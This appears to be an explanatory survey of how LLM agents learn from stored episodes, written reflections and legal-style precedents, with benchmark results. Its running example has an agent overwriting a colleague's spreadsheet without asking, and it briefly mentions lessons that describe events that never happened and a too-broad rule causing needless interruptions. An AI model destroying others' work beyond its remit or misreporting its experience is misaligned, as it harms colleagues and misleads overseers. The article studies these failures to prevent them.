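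When the language model answers a new prompt, it generates 15 possible continuations of up to 256 tokens. ALEC embeds each one together with the text so far, finds the five nearest stored texts and averages their scores, weighted by cosine similarity. It picks the continuation with the highest average, or, if the top two are very close, the one to which the language model assigns the highest probability. The process repeats until the response is complete.

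Do and colleagues measured how often the reward model preferred ALEC's response to the unaided model's:

| Share of responses preferred (%) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 52.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 51.9 | 55.8 |

Fine-tuning the models on the same small budget of scores left them close to 50%, between 46% and 54%.

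The choice of encoder had a large effect, as the worked example would suggest. Llama-2's harmlessness figure fell from 60.9% to 54.3% when the embeddings came from Llama-2 itself instead of a dedicated sentence encoder. Retrieving the farthest texts instead of the nearest lowered it to 52.3%. On helpfulness, the farthest texts still gave 56.0%, so about half of the helpfulness gain did not depend on finding similar examples.

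The harmlessness results also look weaker when a different model judges them. The table uses the same reward model that supplied the scores in memory, and that model agrees with human labels on harmlessness only about 74% of the time. Do and colleagues used another language model, Command-R+, to compare ALEC with a rival method on 200 harmlessness prompts, in a test with Llama-2 and shorter continuations. ALEC won 12% of the comparisons, lost 9% and drew 79%. Under the reward model, ALEC had been well ahead of that rival, scoring 60.9% against the unaided model while the rival scored 46.5%. ALEC did much better on helpfulness when Command-R+ was the judge, winning 53% of comparisons and losing 11%.

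ALEC uses its memory only to choose among continuations that the model generates, and never adds it to the model's context. The memory therefore cannot make an agent ask permission if none of the 15 continuations includes a request for it. It has no effect when the model generates only one continuation, but with three, Vicuna's harmlessness figure was already 63.1%.

Tracing a decision is also harder in ALEC than in the worked example, because ALEC changes old records when it writes new ones. It moves the scores of sufficiently similar texts toward the new score, with an update rate of 0.5. If the draft episode were the spreadsheet episode's only close neighbor, adding the spreadsheet episode would lower the draft's score from +1 to 0. Deleting the spreadsheet episode afterwards would give an estimate of +0.25, whereas an agent that had never stored it would estimate +1.

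### Memento: learning which case to retrieve

In Memento, the language model does read the old cases. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent that answers research questions with web searches and other tools. One model, GPT-4.1, plans the work, and another carries out the steps. Each case in the store consists of a task, the final plan and a mark for success or failure. When a new question arrives, the planner receives a few of these cases along with it. The paper describes the agent's behavior as

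π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c)

The retrieval policy μ gives the probability of picking case c from the store M for task s, and p is the probability that the language model then takes action a. Zhou and colleagues keep the language model fixed and improve μ.

They tried two kinds of retrieval. The simpler one takes the cases with the highest cosine similarity. The other trains a small network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that showing case c will lead to success on task s. After each task, the result r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training reduces the loss

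−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

This is gradient descent, but it changes only the small network. Over time, the agent can learn that a case with similar wording is unhelpful and that a less obvious one works better. What it learns depends on what counts as success, as with any method that retrieves cases by their estimated value.

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent with and without access to past cases on three benchmarks, and access improved its scores on all three. A language model scored the answers against reference answers. The average score across seven sets of research questions rose from 72.2 to 80.4. The score rose from 89.7 to 95.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and from 17.4 to 24.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

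A few cases were enough to get the full benefit. In a separate comparison on the research questions, the score was 72.2 with no cases, 77.9 with one, 78.5 with four and 78.1 with 32. Most of the improvement came from the first case, so the choice of that case can matter a great deal.

The evidence that Memento keeps improving as its store grows is weaker. Over five rounds on the research questions, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.9% with similarity-based retrieval and from 80.5% to 85.4% with learned retrieval. But the same agent without any cases rose from 78.7% to 84.5%, so something other than the case store must explain most of the improvement. Learned retrieval ended only about half a point ahead of similarity-based retrieval.

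### What changes when a language model reads the record

Memento's formula resembles the weighted average in episodic control, but its last term is very different because each record contributes text instead of a number. A record's effect therefore depends on how the model interprets the text, whereas in episodic control its effect on the estimate is fixed once the similarities are known.

A model that reads the descriptions of both situations can correct a bad match. Suppose the file that blocks the inventory report turns out to be the agent's own output from the day before. The spreadsheet episode still has a similarity of 0.9, so the weighted average still favors asking. The model can notice that nobody else's work is at stake. It can also choose an action that appears in none of the records, such as saving its report under a new name, whereas the weighted average can only score the actions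 it is given. But the model may miss the one relevant detail in a long record, or draw a lesson about spreadsheets when the lesson was about colleagues. It may also ignore the record and follow the tendencies already in its weights.

Having the model read episodes can also make its behavior change less abruptly. Suppose the model overwrites 10% of the time after it reads the spreadsheet episode and 80% of the time after it reads either of the others. If software picks one episode at random, in proportion to similarity, the overall rate is 43%. Lowering the spreadsheet's similarity from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the rate only to 47%, although the same change reversed the decision in the worked example. Deleting the episode still raises it to 80%. Memento instead shows the model the top few cases together, so a small change in similarity can still push a case out of the context. Deleting a case also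 lets the next one in, and the model may read the remaining cases differently alongside the new one.

A person can still see which episodes the model received but can no longer calculate how much each one contributed to the decision. They can only estimate an episode's contribution by removing it and running the task many times.

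## How does a written reflection guide a later decision?

With a reflection, the model no longer has to interpret the record of the spreadsheet incident for each new task. But any mistake in the reflection carries over to every task that uses it.

### Reflexion: a lesson between two attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described a design that many later systems build on. A language model, called the actor, attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule. If the attempt fails, a self-reflection model reads the score, the record of the attempt and any earlier lessons, then writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to try next. The actor starts the same task again with that lesson in its context, and the loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. The system usually keeps only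 the last one to three lessons, because the models of the time could read little text at once.

One test used 134 household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in a fridge, in a text game called ALFWorld. The evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds, the agent solved 130 of the tasks. An agent that started over without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 percentage points lower. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so these figures measure how well an agent does when it retries a task it has already seen.

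In one of these tasks, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, picked up the mug, went to the second desk and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and it noted that the lamp was on the first desk. On the next attempt it succeeded while still taking the mug first, so the order had not mattered. The lamp's location had helped, but it would be useless in any other room.

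Shinn and colleagues also tested whether adding a reflection to a stored episode helps, using 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent that saw its latest attempt and a reflection on it scored 8 points higher than one that saw only the attempt. Because the agent with the reflection also saw the attempt, the result does not show that a reflection could replace a stored episode. The evaluator in this test also knew the correct answers.

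The design is much weaker when the agent has to judge itself, which Shinn and colleagues name as a limitation. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell whether a program already worked and so made harmful edits. Self-written tests can also be too lenient. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%.

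After the file incident, an agent whose evaluator checked only that the forecast went out would have written no reflection at all.

### Lessons for tasks the agent has not seen

Reflexion applies its lessons to the task that produced them. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted lessons for new tasks, so they first had an agent practise on a training set. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and kept a list of insights. Finally, the agent got one attempt at each test task.

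GPT-4 could add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new insight started with a count of two. Edits and upvotes raised the count, downvotes lowered it, and the software removed any insight that reached zero. At test time the agent received the whole list, along with the most similar successful episodes. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two kinds of memory separately:

| Success rate (%) | Wikipedia questions | Household tasks |
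|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28 | 40 |
| Episodes only | 31 | 55 |
| Insights only | 36 | 50 |
| Both | 39 | 59 |

Insights helped more with the questions, which required general research habits, while episodes helped more with the household tasks, which required exact sequences of actions. How much the insights helped also depended heavily on who wrote them and what material they drew on. On the questions, success fell from 39% to 32% when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the insights, and insights written by people also gave 32%. Adding Reflexion-style reflections to the source material cut success to 29%, barely above the rate with no memory. Zhao and colleagues suspected that some of those reflections described things that had not happened.

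ExpeL gives every task the same list, while *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrieves lessons by task. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. For a new task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the context. On 684 web tasks, this raised success from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A system that stored whole successful episodes and used the same retrieval method gained only 1.6 and 0.9 points.

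ReasoningBank also learns from failures. Its success rate on the shopping tasks was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added, a difference of about six tasks. The judge that decided whether each attempt had succeeded agreed with the true outcome only 73% of the time, but in simulations, raising its accuracy to 90% made little difference.

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, found that adding lessons from every new attempt often worked worse than adding them only from successes, probably because a single failure gives too little context for a diagnosis. Their system therefore tests a lesson from a failure by trying the task again, and keeps it only if the new attempt succeeds. It stores each lesson with a description of when to use it, and finds lessons by searching those descriptions. With this memory, the model Qwen3-8B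 succeeded on 34.9% of attempts, averaged over two benchmarks, roughly matching the 35.6% of the larger Qwen3-14B without memory.

The same system deletes a lesson if the agent has retrieved it often but rarely succeeded with it. That makes sense for skills but is risky for a lesson about permission. If success means sending the forecast by five o'clock, waiting for a colleague's reply will sometimes count as failure, and the system may delete the lesson even though the agent did what the user wanted by following it.

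### How much detail to keep

As lessons accumulate, a developer may want the model to rewrite them into a shorter summary. But a rewrite can discard so much that accuracy drops sharply, a problem Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They tested a system in which the model rewrote its entire memory after every task. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without any memory.

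ACE updates a "playbook" through small additions instead of full rewrites. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into items to add. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges the additions and removes near-duplicates, so updating one item leaves the others unchanged.

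On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average across the benchmark's four scores from 42.4 to 59.4. The average still rose to 57.2 when the lesson writer could not see the correct solutions, because running the code showed what had failed. A financial labelling task had no such signal. When ACE learned during that test, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them.

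*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) reports more recent results. On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 72.0% to 80.4%, and IBM's own system raised it from 79.8% to 89.3%. The gains were similar, at 8.4 and 9.5 points, so most of the gap between the final scores comes from different starting prompts. IBM's system also used about 40% as many tokens per task as ACE. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, had little room to improve, and rose from 92.3% to 95.2%.

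IBM's system extracted 290 lessons from DeepSeek's practice runs and merged near-duplicates into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each. When Jayaram and colleagues asked instead for a short list of highly relevant rules, the model wrote twelve that read well but raised the score by only 2.9 points. Much of the guidelines' benefit came from advice for specific situations that a summary would leave out.

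A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with less:

| Guidelines in context | DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Selected | 85.7 (47 guidelines) | 55.4 (about 29) |
| All | 89.3 (191 guidelines) | 51.2 (199) |

The gap between 55.4% and 51.2% is seven tasks out of 168, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise. They also picked the best setting on the test tasks themselves, which inflates its score. So the result only suggests that a weak model can have too many lessons. ReasoningBank provides some support. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks, success fell steadily from 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task to 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons conflicted or added noise.

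So a lesson about values, such as how to treat other people's files, may have less effect once an agent has accumulated two hundred tips about spreadsheets, even though the lesson's wording is unchanged.

### What the writer learns from

A model writing a reflection has more information when it knows the right answer than when it knows only that something went wrong. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions with known answers. One model answered each training question. A critic model then saw the correct answer and wrote a three-part critique covering whether the response was right, why, and a more general lesson. The critic had to restate the correct answer first because critics sometimes kept their own wrong beliefs even after seeing it.

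For each test question, the answering model received the five most similar training questions, with either the critiques or just the correct answers. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, had the largest gain, on a task that involved ranking items by several conditions. Its accuracy rose 24.8 percentage points, from 60.8% with answers alone to 85.6% with critiques by OpenAI's o4-mini and a summary of all the critiques. Most gains were much smaller.

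The tasks on which critiques helped also differed between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini gained little or nothing from critiques on the ranking task and two sets of medical questions, which Hassell and colleagues group as factual. They gained more when predicting which games, books, anime and films a particular user would choose, with GPT-4o-mini improving on three of the four datasets and o4-mini on all four. By contrast, open models using critiques they wrote themselves mostly gained on the factual data and did not gain consistently on preferences.

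Hassell and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy fell when a critique argued for the wrong answer instead of the right one. The OpenAI models followed critiques about preferences almost completely, since their training could not have taught them what an anonymous user likes. All the models resisted critiques more on one of the medical datasets. Mixtral and the small Llama 3.1 8B responded less to critiques about preferences than to bare answers, which fits their poorer results on preferences. Whether a colleague minds an agent replacing her spreadsheet is more like a preference than a medical fact, so an agent may be quite easy to persuade either way.

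The critiques of individual cases also worked better than a summary of all of them. With the two OpenAI models, they gave higher accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons.

In the banking study by Tablan and colleagues, the kind of feedback determines what the agent may write. They call learning from a verdict alone *experience* and learning from a correction *instruction*. If the agent fails and isn't given the solution, it can record only what to avoid. If it is given the solution, it has to write a rule saying what to do and when. If the forecast user had only marked the job as failed, the lesson could be "When a colleague's file blocks the script, do not overwrite it." The complaint that the agent should have asked allows a more useful lesson that includes what to do instead.

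Mistral Large, an open model, solved 13 of the 97 tasks at least once without memory, 16 with experience and 32 with instruction. With Claude Sonnet 5, instruction raised the success rate per attempt from 24.8% to 39.7%. The correction came from the same task that the agent then retried, with a newly simulated customer each time. The study therefore shows that agents can use lessons when a situation recurs, but not that they can handle new kinds of request.

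Tablan and colleagues also measured reliability, as the chance that the agent would follow a success on one attempt with a success on the next. For Mistral this was 61% without memory, 65% with instruction and 88% with experience. Instruction may have scored lower than experience because it let the agent solve harder tasks that it otherwise could not, whereas experience mostly preserved solutions the agent could find itself. The figure without memory was as high as 61% because the agent's successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks. Instruction therefore greatly increased what Mistral could do without clearly making it more consistent. For Claude Sonnet 5, reliability rose from 70% to 83%.

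Mistral's progress does not show up in a stricter measure, success on all four attempts, which was 3.1% in every condition. An agent that fails once, learns the lesson and then succeeds three times in a row scores zero on this measure.

The score here also depended on which model wrote the lessons. Mistral scored 28.9% when it read the finished set of lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the advantage came from starting with a full memory, but Mistral reached only 23.7% with its own lessons, even on its fourth attempt.

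### One incident, two lessons

Suppose the forecast user's complaint reaches the agent and it writes one of these reflections:

- **Too narrow:** "If the sales forecast spreadsheet blocks the script, ask its owner before overwriting it."
- **Too broad:** "Always ask before changing an existing file."

Both fit the incident, and both would have prevented the damage. They differ in later tasks, assuming that the software retrieves the reflection and the model follows it:

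| Later situation | Narrow lesson | Broad lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The same spreadsheet blocks next month's forecast | Asks | Asks |
| Another colleague's file blocks the inventory report | No guidance | Asks |
| The agent's own old draft is in the way | No guidance | Asks needlessly |
| A colleague's calendar entry blocks a meeting | No guidance | No guidance |

When a lesson doesn't cover a situation, the agent relies on its weights and whatever else is in its context, and may well overwrite the file. The broad lesson prevents this but makes the agent interrupt people about its own drafts. It is also too narrow, because it covers only files, not other things that belong to colleagues.

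The incident alone doesn't determine which lesson is right, and the toy agent with two weights faced the same ambiguity. A language model that writes a reflection can do better by using background knowledge, in this case that people care more about their own work than about an agent's temporary files. But a writer with different background knowledge could draw the distinction differently.

The developer influences that choice through the instructions for writing lessons. ExpeL's prompt forbids mentioning the attempts, because all rules should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". ReasoningBank's instructions also rule out lessons tied to particular websites or requests. Tablan and colleagues instead require the rule to name the customer's goal, the behaviour that distinguishes the situation from similar ones, and the exact values that mattered. Given the same incident, a model would probably lean towards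 the broad lesson under the first two prompts and the narrow one under the last.

Retrieval can further narrow a lesson's scope. ExpeL would show the broad lesson to the agent on every task. ReasoningBank would store it under the forecast task, so the agent might not retrieve it when moving a file for an unrelated job.

A lesson can also become too broad because its writer leaves out a condition. Several of the practice runs studied by Jayaram and colleagues supported a guideline that an agent reading a long list from an app should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit. In one task, the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest. The number of supporting runs showed that the lesson came up often but not that it was correct as written,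 and a person had to reword it.

One remedy is to start with a narrow lesson and widen it only when evidence supports doing so. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task, because a rule that helps with one kind may do harm in another, and argues that a lesson should have support from several kinds before it applies everywhere. Tablan and colleagues let an agent combine two rules when similar situations turn out to need different actions. If a user later complains that the agent asked about its own draft, the agent could write: "When an existing file blocks the task, ask if someone else saved it last, and overwrite it if you made it yourself." The rule would not cover the calendar entry until a similar mistake happened there, or until a writer decided that the original complaint was about colleagues' work rather than files.

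## Can remembered cases teach values as well as skills?

An agent can usually check a skill for itself. If it changes how its script reads a spreadsheet, it can run the script repeatedly to see whether it fails. No such test can show whether sending a forecast on time was worth losing a morning of a colleague's edits. For that, the agent has to rely on someone's verdict, and the verdict counts because of who gave it. The user who set the task, the colleague who lost her work and the manager responsible for both of them have standing to say what the agent should have done, but a stranger who reads the log does not.

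Such verdicts are scarce, so an agent has to learn a lot from each one. Courts have the same problem and handle it through precedent, which requires them to respect earlier decisions in similar disputes. Legal philosophers and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly what "respect" requires, and most of those requirements apply to an agent's stored episodes.

### A decided case as a ranking of reasons

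The philosopher John Horty's reason model describes a case as a set of factors, each of which favors one side. In the file incident the two sides are courses of action: asking first and overwriting. That the file belongs to a colleague favors asking, and the deadline favors overwriting. In the notation of *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a precedent is a triple

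c = (s, X, x)

where s is the set of all the factors in the case, x is the outcome, and X is the reason for it, a set of factors from s that all favor x.

The decision ranks the reason X above whatever was present on the losing side. For the file incident, where the user's verdict was that the agent should have asked because the file was a colleague's, this gives

{deadline} < {colleague's file}

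The winning reason still outranks the losing side if factors are added to that reason or removed from the losing side. A later decision is acceptable only if the ranking it creates is consistent with those already on record.

Suppose a different colleague's file now blocks the inventory report, which is also due at five. To overwrite the file, the agent would have to rank the deadline above it ({colleague's file} < {deadline}). That contradicts the first case, so the agent has to ask.

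Now suppose that this colleague is on a flight and nobody can reach her before five. Her absence is a reason to overwrite the file that was not present in the first case. If the agent overwrites the file and gives both the deadline and her absence as its reason, the new ranking is {colleague's file} < {deadline, unreachable}. This is consistent with the first case, because a deadline and an absence together may outweigh something that a deadline alone does not. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Leaving the file alone and sending the report late would also be consistent with the first case. Someone entitled to decide must therefore choose between the two, and their decision becomes another precedent.

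Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives simple criteria that software can use to check whether a precedent binds a new case, looking only at the differences between the two cases. For a single precedent to bind in the reason model, the new case must contain the whole reason that decided the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

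How far a precedent reaches therefore depends on the reason someone gave for it. Suppose the record also notes that the colleague had been editing the file that morning, which is a second factor in favor of asking. If the user complained only that the file was hers, the reason is ownership. If the user gave no reason, a cautious reader would treat all the factors on the winning side as the reason. That version is called the result model, and it binds only cases at least as strong as the original:

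| Later case, always with a deadline | Reason given: "it was her file" | No reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's file, edited today | Must ask | Must ask |
| A colleague's file, untouched for months | Must ask | Open |
| A colleague's file, edited today, colleague unreachable | Open | Open |
| The agent's own draft | Open | Open |

An agent that writes a reflection has to guess whether the lesson is narrow or broad. When a person gives the verdict, they can settle much of that question by adding a brief explanation. A memory system that stores only the verdict loses the most useful part of the feedback.

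The model handles deadlines crudely because a factor is either present or absent. A precedent about a routine forecast would also bind an agent with one minute left to stop a mistaken payment of a million dollars, unless someone had listed the size of the payment as a separate factor. Prakken also examines versions with dimensions, which come in degrees. In such a version, the verdict could bind only when the pressure to overwrite is no greater than in the original case. Priorities can also vary with context. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which brings Horty's work on reasons into reinforcement learning, describes some theories in which the order of the reasons is fixed and others in which further reasons determine it. For example, a notice that a folder holds only disposable copies might be a reason to rank deadlines above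 ownership in that folder.

### Early programs for ethical cases

All of this assumes that someone has already picked out the factors. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Bruce McLaren worked on two programs that reasoned with ethical cases, and both relied on people to pick out the factors. Truth-Teller compared two dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth and listed the reasons they shared and the reasons that distinguished them. SIROCCO took a new problem in engineering ethics and suggested relevant past cases and provisions of the engineers' professional code. It drew on the published decisions of an ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, so its cases came with verdicts from people with the authority to give them.

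McLaren's paper on SIROCCO is titled "Extensionally defining principles and cases in ethics" (cited in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020). Defining a principle extensionally means defining it by its instances. An engineer learns little from the principle "Hold public safety paramount" until she has seen several cases in which the board applied it and several in which it did not.

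Neither program could read an ordinary description of a case, so people first had to encode the facts in a formal language. Both programs found and compared material but left the decision to a person. A language model can read almost any ordinary description of a case, and it is tempting to let it make the decision too.

### Past decisions against written rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether past decisions guide judgment better than written rules. The method retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case. A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and software then derives the decision from the verdicts of the precedents. In the comparison condition, the person or model received the relevant written guidelines and decided directly.

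One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. For the ratings, Chen and Zhang separated people who had been targets of toxic content online from those who had only seen it. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 other participants, and counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided.

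| Gain in accuracy over written rules (percentage points) | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains in the last row were not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest this community is so permissive that even ambiguous comments usually stay up, leaving less for precedents to clarify.

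These are large effects, but the measure favors precedents somewhat. The past cases and the test cases came from the same pool of decisions, so the retrieved cases carried information about the community's behavior that its guidelines may have left out. Accuracy here means agreement with the community's habits, so if moderators had been removing comments unfairly, the method would have learned to do the same.

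Another result is more relevant to agents. After marking the precedents, the human participants also made their own decisions, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules. Seeing the right cases helped these groups only when the precedents determined the outcome. The pattern was reversed in the AmItheAsshole community, where free decisions beat the rules by 20.0 points.

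An agent that reads stored episodes in its context is much more like the participants who decided freely. It reads about the spreadsheet incident and then does what it thinks best. Chen and Zhang could not test this with a language model because the full set of precedents did not fit in the model's context. Their model judged each past case in a separate prompt and never made the final decision. The gains of 20 to 33 points came from a system in which a model chooses the precedents and ordinary code applies them. A developer who wants those gains for an agent's values might need a similar check outside the model, perhaps one that blocks an overwrite whenever the decision in an applicable precedent was not to overwrite.

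Chen and Zhang's participants also marked whether a case applied but not why, which saved work. In Horty's terms, the system records which precedents governed a decision but not the reasons in them. A person who disagrees with an outcome can therefore see that it came from the spreadsheet incident, but not whether ownership or the morning's edits decided it.

### Building a set of cases on purpose

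An agent that learns only from its own mistakes gets a skewed sample of cases, because it learns of a mistake when a colleague complains but not when a colleague restores a backup without telling it. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose assembling the cases deliberately instead. They worked through this process for legal advice, where an AI system has to choose whether to answer in detail, answer in general terms, ask a question or decline.

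The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts from the US and UK discussed which kinds of answer were appropriate and what would change their minds. For a question from a mobile game company that sells its users' data, for example, the experts wanted to know where the company operated and whether any of its users were minors. GPT-4 then wrote variations of each question by changing details like these. In the game company's case, the advertisers might collect no data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it. In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer would be, and fix variations that make no sense.

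The variations can show which details matter when a single incident leaves that unclear. For example, a second case might differ from the file incident only in that the colleague has not touched her file for months. If people still want the agent to ask, the morning's edits were not essential to their judgment. A set of such pairs can reveal the reason for asking even when nobody states it.

Feng and colleagues describe how to build the repository but do not report whether a model behaves better with one. Caputo notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which was largely written in 2024, that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model.

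### The case for precedents

Caputo compares case-based alignment with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback from another model that applies written principles. A model given a principle such as "be fair" has to interpret fairness using its training data, and the people who wrote the principle may not learn how the model interpreted it until it acts. A set of decided cases shows more precisely what the word means. Caputo concedes that the model still brings its own understanding of fairness to the cases, but they can still teach it something, just as a lawyer who knows what the words of a statute mean learns more from seeing how courts have used them.

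His other argument is that people who disagree about principles can still agree about cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who would never agree on a theory of justice often agree on the outcome of a case and on a modest explanation for it. He called these incompletely theorized agreements. One of the user's coworkers may think that the spreadsheet was the colleague's property, another that a morning's work matters more than a deadline, and a third that people will stop using shared folders if agents overwrite things. All three can agree that the agent should have asked. A developer who had to write down the correct principle first would have to choose among their reasons.

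When people have to agree on less, the agent also learns less from each agreement. Under the reason model, if the three coworkers can at least agree on "it was her file", the precedent binds every later case that involves a colleague's file and no new considerations on the other side. If they agree only on the outcome, only the result model applies, and the precedent binds far fewer cases.

### Who picks the cases, and what counts as similar

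Caputo also criticizes the approach. In *Case Repositories*, legal experts choose the dimensions along which cases vary, so a consideration that none of them raised never enters the repository. He would rather have the public choose principles, have a language model generate many applications of each one, and have people judge those. If people who started from different principles reach the same verdict on a case, the system can treat that verdict as a fixed point. This widens participation, but the considerations that people judge then depend partly on the model that generates the cases. Caputo himself says such models tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data, so they could leave out the same unusual considerations that the experts missed.

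The deeper objection is that any two cases have countless similarities and differences. The inventory file resembles the sales spreadsheet in its format, its folder and its owner's job title, and an agent cannot learn from cases which resemblances matter unless it already has some idea of what matters. Sunstein accepts this but replies that general principles are no better, since a judge can bend a vague principle toward almost any result. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization. Justice Holmes used analogies in his opinion, but on Sunstein's reading the decision was driven by a very general idea of public welfare that Holmes never tested against comparable cases. In later work, Sunstein conceded that analogy needs some theory behind it, and Caputo recommends using principles to decide which similarities matter and cases to work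 out what the principles mean.

CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from cases, is a practical version of this mixture. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that CATO arranged its factors in a hierarchy, and one factor could stand in for another only if the two had a common ancestor. For the file agent, "someone edited this today" and "someone marked this as in use" might both fall under "someone is relying on this file". A precedent about the first would then have some force in a case about the second. The hierarchy is a small theory of what matters that a person can read and object to, unlike the theory of similarity in an embedding, which nobody can read.

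Precedents can also conflict. If one user told the agent on Monday that overwriting a colleague's file was fine and another complained about it on Tuesday, both verdicts may apply to a third case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes how legal systems handle such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. An agent could similarly let a manager's verdict override a user's, and a recent verdict override an older one of equal rank. It can do this only if its memory records who gave each verdict and when, but a reflection such as "Ask before changing files you do not own" contains neither.

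Some philosophers doubt that any of this is reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, there is no consensus on why arguments from precedent should have rational force, and it is unclear why the similarity of two situations is a reason to treat them alike. If the first verdict was wrong, following it repeats the mistake. Sunstein's answer is partly that precedents make decisions stable and predictable. This answer seems better for agents than for courts. A colleague who has once seen the agent ask will leave her files in the shared folder because she assumes it will ask again, and she can no longer rely on that if the agent reasons its way to a cleverer policy.

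### Do agents learn norms from experience?

So far, people have supplied the verdicts in a convenient form. At work, an agent would more often have to infer a norm from who gets told off for what. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference in a simulated world of small rooms, such as a café and a post office. A newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other six to ten or so characters follow a hidden norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. The 50 norms are arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so a model cannot already know them from its training.

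The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, during which it keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then takes a test with its final statement, which it cannot revise. NormGym therefore tests the reflection route from writing the lesson to using it. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer finishes both errands without any violations.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 44.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro managed only 24.0%. The errands were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from writing the wrong lesson rather than ignoring a correct one. Human participants reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it overstates how well people typically did.

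The models learned mainly from being punished. Their statements improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it must keep its distance from members of another group. It watched other characters make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, but revised the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either entirely or along with their own mistakes.

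An office agent that learned this way would have to destroy somebody's edits before it picked up a norm that it could have inferred from watching its colleagues leave each other's files alone. Offices also give weaker signals than NormGym does, because complaints arrive late, in private, or never. However, an agent can often guess an office norm from background knowledge, which Li and colleagues designed their norms to prevent.

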